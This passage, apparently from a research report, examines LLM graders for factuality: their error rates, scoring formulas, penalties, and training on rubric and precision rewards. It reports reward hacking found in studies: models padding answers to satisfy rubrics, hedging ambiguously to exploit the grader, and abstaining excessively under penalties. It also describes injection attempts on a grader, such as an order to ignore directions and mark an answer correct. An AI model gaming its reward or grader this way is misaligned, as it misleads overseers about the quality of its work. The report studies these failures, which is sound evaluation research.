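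Tamber and colleagues had three models grade one another's answers and found no clear favouritism. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the fewest hallucinations in o3-mini's answers, and o3-mini flagged the fewest in Gemini's.

A grader's own knowledge can also lead it to misjudge an answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that graders often failed to follow reference answers that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A grader might therefore reject an answer that matches an unusual but correct source.

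### RAND's case for a single rubric

There are several ways to ask a grader for a score, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, compared five:

- **Single rubric**: the grader reads the instructions and the scoring scale and gives one score.
- **Metaprompting**: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona and examples.
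- **DSPy prompt optimisation**: a program called DSPy tries out different prompts on artificial examples and keeps the best.
- **Criteria decomposition**: a language model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights using 85 artificial examples.
- **List of items**: the grader checks each item on an existing checklist separately, and the program adds up the results.

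Researchers tested the methods on four kinds of material that experts had already scored. The first was 235 school essays, marked from 1 to 6. The second was replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 according to how many of three people thought the model had complied. The third was 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own checklist of 1 to 22 items. The fourth was logs of AI agents trying to order DNA online, scored from 0 to 6.

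The error measure is normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. On the essay scale, an error of 13% is about two thirds of a mark. The table gives the average error for five grading models, calculated from the published results. A dash means RAND didn't test that combination.

| | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
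|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| DSPy optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on everything except the biology answers. Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with all five models on the essays and the harmful requests, although with GPT-4.1 the difference on essays was tiny.

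Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares their main models with weaker graders that also used a single rubric, so the improvement came from better models. The evidence for the single rubric comes from comparisons within the same model, like those in the table.

The report also compares GPT-4.1 with a few non-experts. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was about 3 points lower than theirs. On the biology answers, the two didn't differ significantly once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. Marking 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 did it in ten seconds for 19 cents. All five main models are old by 2026 standards, and none is a reasoning model.

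### The case for splitting

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calling the grader separately for each criterion. They argue that when a grader judges everything at once, a good impression of one quality may affect its verdict on another. Separate verdicts also show where the grader is weak. In their test on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, which a single overall score would have hidden. However, they didn't compare separate criteria with a single rubric, so they don't show that separating the criteria makes the final score more accurate.

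Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared graders directly. The graders judged whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a given answer, and incomplete answers counted as partly supported. In one test, the incomplete answers gave only half of the reference's facts, all correctly. The table shows how often each grader recognised these answers as incomplete.

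| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer into statements | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Doesn't split anything | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Splits the reference into key points | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Splitting the answer into statements made graders worse at this task, because a list of those statements doesn't show what the answer left out. Splitting the reference gave graders a list to check the answer against. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, splitting the answer worked at least as well as not splitting it, and significantly better with two of the four graders.

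The result also depends on what the labels mean. Zhang labelled a small sample by hand and marked nine of the ten incomplete answers as supported, because what they included was correct. Splitting the reference ranked last when judged by those labels.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict between RAND's result and the case for splitting. An essay mark is an expert's overall impression. Criteria decomposition replaced that impression with separate criteria made up by a language model, then fitted their weights to artificial essays. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 9.0% on the artificial essays and 14.2% on real ones, so the weights may fit the artificial essays too closely.

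Coverage of key points, by contrast, is by definition a count. The closest match is RAND's biology checklists, where graders had the lowest average error when they checked item by item. Most of the gain came from one weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

The DNA logs fit this explanation less well, because every model did worse when it checked items separately. A step in a long log may be hard to judge without the others. Checking items separately therefore seems most useful when experts have already written a list of separate facts, and least useful when a program has to infer how an expert reached one overall mark.

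### Finer labels and attempts at manipulation

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, January 2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 72B as a grader of schoolchildren's short answers to science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer and the rubric. When it chose only between "correct" and "incorrect", it agreed with the human labels 76% of the time, with a κ of 0.51. With five labels, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", agreement fell to 57% and κ to 0.34.

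The grader was generally too lenient and often marked irrelevant answers as partly correct. Systems that give partial credit, or that distinguish unsupported statements from contradicted ones, are therefore likely to make more mistakes than those that give a simple yes or no.

Deng and colleagues also tried to trick the grader by replacing answers with text such as "Solution", an order to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, or a fake grading result. The grader rejected more than 90% of these. In some of the failures, it received only the word "solution" and filled in the missing explanation from the reference answer. None of these simple attacks hid an instruction inside a plausible wrong answer, which might be harder to detect.

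Replacing words in pupils' answers with synonyms reduced the grader's accuracy more than typing errors did. However, some of the automatic replacements changed the meaning of the answer, so some of the lower marks were justified.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a grader wrongly flags 2% of supported statements, and that its mistakes are independent. A faultless answer with 30 statements then has a 0.98^30 = 0.55 chance of getting through without a false flag. Under an all-or-nothing rule like that of FACTS Grounding, it would fail 45% of the time, while its precision would still average 98%. The table gives the chance that a faultless answer passes:

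| False flags | 10 statements | 30 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

Mistakes often come in groups, because a grader that misreads one passage may wrongly flag several statements about it. As a result, more faultless answers receive no flags than if the same number of mistakes were spread randomly across statements.

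Graders wrongly flag some kinds of sentence nearly every time. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, RAGAS gave all 20 hand-labelled answers a faithfulness score below 1, so a rule requiring a score of 1 would have failed all of them, including five that the author considered clean. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The author doesn't consider this a flaw, since RAGAS measures whether an answer stays within the text it was given.

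With a penalty, a false flag costs more than the lost credit. If a supported statement earns 1 point and an unsupported one loses k points, each false flag costs 1 + k. The faultless answer with 30 statements can expect 0.6 false flags, so it loses this much on average:

| Penalty (k) | Cost of one false flag | Average loss out of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
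| 9 | 10 | 6.0 |

A missed error has the opposite effect, and an invented statement that gets past the grader gains 1 + k points.

Errors in both directions also make good and bad models look more alike. With FaithJudge's error rates, the relationship is:

Measured rate = 0.81 × true rate + 0.13 × (1 − true rate)

FaithJudge would measure a hallucination rate of about 20% for a model that hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, and about 34% for one that hallucinates in 30%. It would rank the two models correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 14. Its verdicts on single summaries are much less useful. Of 100 summaries by the better model, it would flag about 8 that contain hallucinations and 12 that don't. Its error rates should be lower on ordinary articles than on FaithBench, which contains difficult ones.

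A team that knows its grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. This corrects the average but doesn't show which flags are wrong. The correction also fails if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

### What the remedies achieve

The most common remedy is a majority vote among several graders. If three graders were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. In the FaithJudge test, three graders with balanced accuracies of 73% to 80% reached only 81% together, presumably because they tended to make the same mistakes. Adding o3-mini, the best grader, brought the vote to 80%, below the 84% o3-mini achieved alone. In a wider test that included questions and business descriptions, voting sometimes helped.

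Rao and Callison-Burch got similarly uneven results on their chatbot conversations. Taking a vote among repeated runs of the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4 points. A vote among three different models was right 57% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini alone. Using several graders can still balance out favouritism, as FACTS Grounding intends, but weaker graders can outvote the best one.

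Another remedy is to make graders quote their evidence. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) requires its grader to quote the retrieved passages with each verdict, and provides a separate label, "not enough information", for unsupported claims. A program can then check whether the quoted words appear in the source, and a person can check the verdict without reading the whole text. The graders in Atasoy and colleagues' study had to give a reason and quote the hallucinated words from the summary, which helped people find mistakes in the original labels. But the study didn't test graders without quotations, so it doesn't show that quoting makes a grader more accurate.

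A grader can also decline to judge a criterion. Autorubric has a "cannot assess" verdict, and the user decides how to count it. If an answer meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria, fails one and gets "cannot assess" on the last, it scores 8/9 = 0.89 when the program skips that criterion and 8/10 = 0.80 when the criterion counts as zero. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether allowing this verdict improves accuracy.

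Deng and colleagues tested a related method, in which the grader marked each answer ten times and passed it to a person if the ten marks didn't agree well enough. The table compares the loosest and strictest settings:

| | Answers graded automatically | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, loosest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two labels, strictest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, loosest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
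| Five labels, strictest | 54% | 64.1% |

With five labels, people would have to mark nearly half of the answers to gain about 5 points. The grader was often wrong in the same way every time, and asking it again can't reveal that kind of mistake.

Labelled examples helped most when they concerned the same material as the answer being graded. FaithJudge's annotated summaries raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy by 15 points over its best result without them. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five marked answers as examples for grading university chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but introduced 32 new errors.

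The choice of grading model can matter more than any of these settings. On the chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51% and the small, older Llama 3.1 8B 19%. Changing the examples, the order of the options or the number of votes changed a model's result by at most about 5 points. A language model wrote the reference labels, so the exact figures may be off, but the differences between the three graders are too large for a few wrong labels to explain.

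## How weights and penalties change rankings and behaviour

The formula that turns a grader's labels into a score can determine which of two answers ranks higher, even when every label is correct. The formula matters more once developers train models on the score, because the models then learn to write whatever raises it.

### Answers A and B under competing formulas

The table below applies the main types of formula to the two houseplant answers, with the leaflet as the reference text. Two of the formulas need explaining. The first gives a point for each key point covered and takes off k points for each flagged statement, meaning one that is unsupported or contradicted:

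Score = (key points covered − k × flagged statements) ÷ 8

Answer A covers four points and has no flagged statements, so it scores 4/8 whatever the penalty. Answer B covers seven points and has three flagged statements, so it scores (7 − 3k)/8, where k is the penalty per flagged statement.

The second is a rubric that gives 2 points for each essential point and 1 for each useful one, for a maximum of 13. It deducts 1 point for an unsupported statement and 3 for a contradiction. Answer A earns 8. Answer B earns 12, then loses 2 for its remarks about roots and clay pots and 3 for its advice about feeding, which leaves 7.

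| Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vital coverage | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | B |
| F-score favouring precision (β = 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.73 | A |
| Precision with FActScore's length penalty (setting of 10) | 0.22 | 0.70 | B |
| All-or-nothing | Pass | Fail | A |
| Penalty per flagged statement, k = 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | B |
| Penalty per flagged statement, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
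| Penalty per flagged statement, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | A |
| Rubric with positive and negative points | 8/13 = 0.62 | 7/13 = 0.54 | A |

Answer B covers three more key points than Answer A but also has three more flagged statements. Which answer ranks higher depends on the penalty for a flagged statement relative to the credit for a key point. Strict vital coverage does not penalise flagged statements, so Answer B ranks higher. With k = 1, each flagged statement cancels one covered point and the answers tie. Answer A ranks higher at any larger penalty.

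The F-score contains a similar price, which is easier to see when the formula uses counts. Let S be the number of supported statements (each covers one key point here), M the number of missing points and U the number of flagged statements:

F = (1 + β²) × S ÷ ((1 + β²) × S + β² × M + U)

At β = 1, a missing point and a flagged statement add the same amount to the denominator. But a missing point also means one fewer supported statement, so an omission lowers the score more, and Answer B scores higher. At β = 0.5, a missing point adds only a quarter as much to the denominator as a flagged statement, and Answer A scores higher. Both answers score 0.75 when β is about 0.71 (β² = 0.5).

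FActScore's length penalty depends only on the number of statements, so it doesn't penalise omissions themselves. Its setting of 10 suits biographies. With a setting of 5, Answer A would score 0.78 and beat Answer B, but with a setting of 6 it would score 0.61 and lose.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer loses all credit for one flagged statement but none for omissions, unless it leaves out so much that it fails the eligibility check. Artificial Analysis uses a milder version in its adaptation of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination. Answer B would presumably fail that test for its advice about feeding, but not for its remark about roots.

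That remark, which is true but missing from the leaflet, also affects the other results. If the grader had a gardening encyclopedia that supported it, Answer B would lose one point less on the rubric and tie with Answer A at 8/13. In the formula with k, the answers would tie at k = 1.5 instead of k = 1. If only contradictions counted as errors, k would have to exceed 3 before Answer A scored higher. Judging a penalty therefore requires knowing which statements it applies to.

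Of these formulas, only the rubric contains information about whether a dry plant is worse off than one fertilised too soon, and the rubric's author has to supply it.

### Current models under four penalties

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. On AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1, a model's score at any other penalty is:

Score = 100 × (accuracy − k × share of wrong answers)

The next table recalculates the scores of four leading models. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 combine its net score of 48 with the 50% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon's results in late October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon's row gives upper limits because its net score is at most 46.

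| | Accuracy | Share wrong | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −20 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 65 | 48 | −4 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 59 | 54 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | about 2% | at most 48 | at most 46 | at most 40 | at most 29 |

Fable leads when errors carry no penalty, but falls behind both Carbon and Opus once the penalty reaches one point per error. At a penalty of 4, both Claude models score below a program that always replies "I don't know". At a penalty of 9, Argon would overtake Carbon if Argon answered more than about 39% of the questions correctly, which is possible but not certain.

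Two models swap places at the penalty where the more accurate one's extra correct answers no longer pay for its extra errors:

k = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in share of wrong answers

Fable and Carbon swap places at a penalty of about 9.4 ÷ 17.4 = 0.54 points. The other two pairs among Fable, Opus and Carbon also swap between 0.5 and 0.6. At the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, all three models would score between 56 and 57, too close to rank from rounded figures. Choosing a half-point or whole-point penalty can therefore change which company's model ranks first on this test.

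The columns for 4 and 9 show how the models' existing answers would score. The models might abstain more if the question stated those penalties, as the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did.

A penalty also affects which improvements raise the score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%, and only modestly higher accuracy. Suppose for illustration that accuracy had stayed at 50%. The share of wrong answers would have fallen from 46% to about 26%. That would add nothing to the score at k = 0, about 20 points at k = 1 and about 80 at k = 4.

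### Clipping at zero

Large penalties produce negative scores, which some benchmarks, such as LiveMedBench, clip to zero. Answer B would score −0.25 at k = 3 and −0.63 at k = 4. After clipping, it gets 0 in both cases, the same as a blank answer, even though it contains all five essential instructions. Clipping also means that further errors don't lower the final score of an answer that is already below zero.

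*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) leaves scores unclipped for this reason. It tests the first step of military planning, in which staff officers read orders and intelligence reports and set out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. A model gets ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. The rubrics for the ten crises contain 1,257 items in total, weighted +9, +5 or +2 for things the brief should contain and −5 or −9 for specific mistakes, such as treating an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as confirmed fact. The score uses HealthBench's formula.

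Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example with four items, weighted +9, +5, +2 and −9. The last row of this table is an addition:

| Brief | Score | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first two items, avoids the mistake | 14/16 = 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Meets all three items, makes the mistake | 7/16 = 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Meets none, makes the mistake | −9/16 = −0.56 | 0 |
| Meets none, avoids the mistake | 0/16 = 0 | 0 |

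The last two briefs get the same score after clipping. Clipping scores before averaging them can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model writes the first and third briefs in the table, and another writes two briefs that each meet only the +5 item and avoid the mistake. The first model averages 0.16 and the second 0.31. With clipped scores, the first model's average rises to 0.44, so it ranks above the second.

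Clipping would have made little difference on MA-Bench. The negative items across all ten crises are worth only about 15% as much in total as the positive ones, so even a model that made every listed mistake and met no requirement would score around −0.15. The 20 models the team tested averaged between 0.30 and 0.57.

The weights hardly affected the ranking either. Ranking the models by the unweighted share of items they got right gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is identical). GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but came fifth overall, while Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 3.5. By a rough calculation from the published averages, Astra would catch up only if each critical mistake lost a model well over 100 points instead of 9. On AA-Omniscience, a much smaller change in the penalty reorders the leading models because they differ far more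 in how often they are wrong.

Heavier penalties would also depend on the grader's least reliable verdicts. Four trained planners checked a sample of the grader's work. Its chance-corrected agreement with their majority was between 0.49 and 0.83 for the three kinds of positive item, but only 0.21 for the most serious mistakes. On 22 verdicts about such mistakes, the grader found the mistake 45% of the time and the planners 9%. Some of this disagreement was confusion over wording, because a "pass" on a negative item means that the brief made the mistake. The team later corrected 13 items that it had worded the wrong way round.

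### Training on precision

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit any gap between the reward and what people want.

When precision is the reward, a model can easily score higher by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes this problem and a second one, in which the model gives a long, accurate answer that contains almost nothing about the subject of the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

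Their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, and measured precision with VeriScore. They first had to cut VeriScore's scoring time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, because training requires thousands of scores. Before any reinforcement learning, they had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. Averaged over six sets of test questions, precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The model also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, so training on the most precise answers may not explain the whole drop.

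A second method trained the model on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Training on these pairs kept the number of supported facts at 25.7 and raised precision to 68%. However, GPT-4o judged the new answers better than the original model's only 38% of the time.

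For reinforcement learning they designed a reward with three parts. F is the number of supported facts and T the number of all facts:

Reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an empty answer doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional fact adds less than the one before. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The settings λ (lambda) and μ (mu) control how much the second and third parts count.

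| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
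| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this test, rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers. They contained more supported facts than before, but some were less relevant to the question. Rewarding both precision and detail made this worse, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. Those answers had the highest precision in the table and many more supported facts, so F1@K would probably have shown a clear improvement, but GPT-4o rated them lowest.

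The relevance part fixed most of this but lowered precision by one or two points, and Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model. They did not have people check the results, and they measured precision with VeriScore during training and with its original form in the final test.

Their reward still favours caution. With natural logarithms, Answer A would score 0.80 for precision and Answer B 0.64. Even with λ = 0.1 and B winning the comparison that A loses, A would still lead by 0.96 to 0.94.

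### Training on rubrics

Rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains, so training on them encourages models to include more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own machine-written rubric. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers during training. It agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

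Afterwards the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Original model | Trained model |
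|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the rubrics. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried 8.6%. During training, answers met more of the first kind, rising from 27.6% to 42.5%, and slightly fewer of the second, falling from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%, probably because a model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any answer. The team didn't train a model on better-balanced rubrics for comparison, so the link between the weights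 and the decline is a correlation.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale on HealthBench, where negative criteria carry more of the weight. The trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while the panel's overall rating of its answers, given without the rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

A poor grader adds its own errors. When GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers instead, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Using this better grader roughly halved the fall in overall quality.

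An obvious remedy is to give the negative criteria more weight. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues) tested this in October 2026 with the same small model and medical questions. It also tested adding two general criteria to every rubric (that everything in the answer be necessary, and that it be correct), rewarding an overall preference, and using the paper's own reward, FORK. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

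| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Preferred to original | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier negative criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

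Heavier negative weights made almost no difference. This fits the Oxford experiment on HealthBench, since a grader can't deduct points for a mistake that isn't listed in the rubric, however large the penalty.

FORK measures precision on everything the model writes. It splits the answer into sentences, and a grader decides which sentences help meet each criterion. Each criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences that help meet it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all criteria reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the F-score of precision and rubric coverage.

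Under this definition, a true but unnecessary sentence lowers precision, so the measure is stricter than FActScore. Answer B's remark about roots would probably lower its precision, and repeating "use fresh compost" would no longer help Answer A.

The choice of β had less predictable effects in training than in scoring. Increasing β from 1 to 1.25 raised coverage from 32.5% to 35.8% and lowered precision from 53.2% to 49.0%, as the formula suggests. Increasing β to 2 gives coverage still more weight, but coverage fell slightly to 35.5% and precision dropped to 43.6%. Ryu and colleagues leave the best value as an open question.

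The preference figures in these two studies also reflect a weighting, because the judges in both were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter one with none. When Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with different instructions, FORK's share rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. A variant that measured precision with criteria written in advance for each question rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, overtaking FORK. They didn't rerun the coverage-only reward, so it is unknown whether its share would have stayed as low as 3.1%.

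Other teams have changed the rubric instead of the formula. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. It also describes another method that leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Developers can also train a model with AA-Omniscience's rule of 1, 0 or −1 points. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this made models too cautious. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,000 short factual questions with different rewards. The last three columns show each version's score at three penalties, calculated from their results.

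| Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 39 | −17 | −183 |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56 | 13 | −119 |
| 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 35 | 23 | −11 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 43 | 26 | −24 |

The fixed penalty cut wrong answers by four fifths, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how training compares answers. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions always score highest in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to find the right answer. In one setting it soon abstained on every question, so all eight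 answers got the same reward and learning stopped.

KARL changes the reward according to what the model seems to know. If at least one of the model's eight answers to a question is correct, a correct answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error loses 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the simple reward with no penalty, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

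Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL gives the best balance, and it ranks first on their own combined measure of reliability. But the ranking also depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The simple reward scores best at penalties below about 0.5, KARL between 0.5 and 1.5, and the fixed penalty above 1.5. Beyond a penalty of about 3, all four versions score worse than one that always abstains.

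The penalty created another loophole. When a language model graded answers as correct, wrong or abstained, the model in training started to write ambiguous ones. The grader could mark a vague answer as correct if it contained the right answer, and as abstained if it didn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 1. A plain answer earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining, while an ambiguous one that the grader always reads favourably earns 0.5.

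Gao and colleagues don't report how often this happened. To fix it, they had a program search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and count any reply containing one as an abstention. The language model then graded only the remaining replies as correct or wrong.

This stops a hedged answer from earning a point, but a hedged wrong answer still incurs no penalty. One of their test questions asks what will probably happen after farmers drive away the hawks that hunt their chickens, and the correct option is that mice and rats will multiply. The model trained with the fixed penalty replied that the number of chickens would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome, and the reply counted as an abstention.
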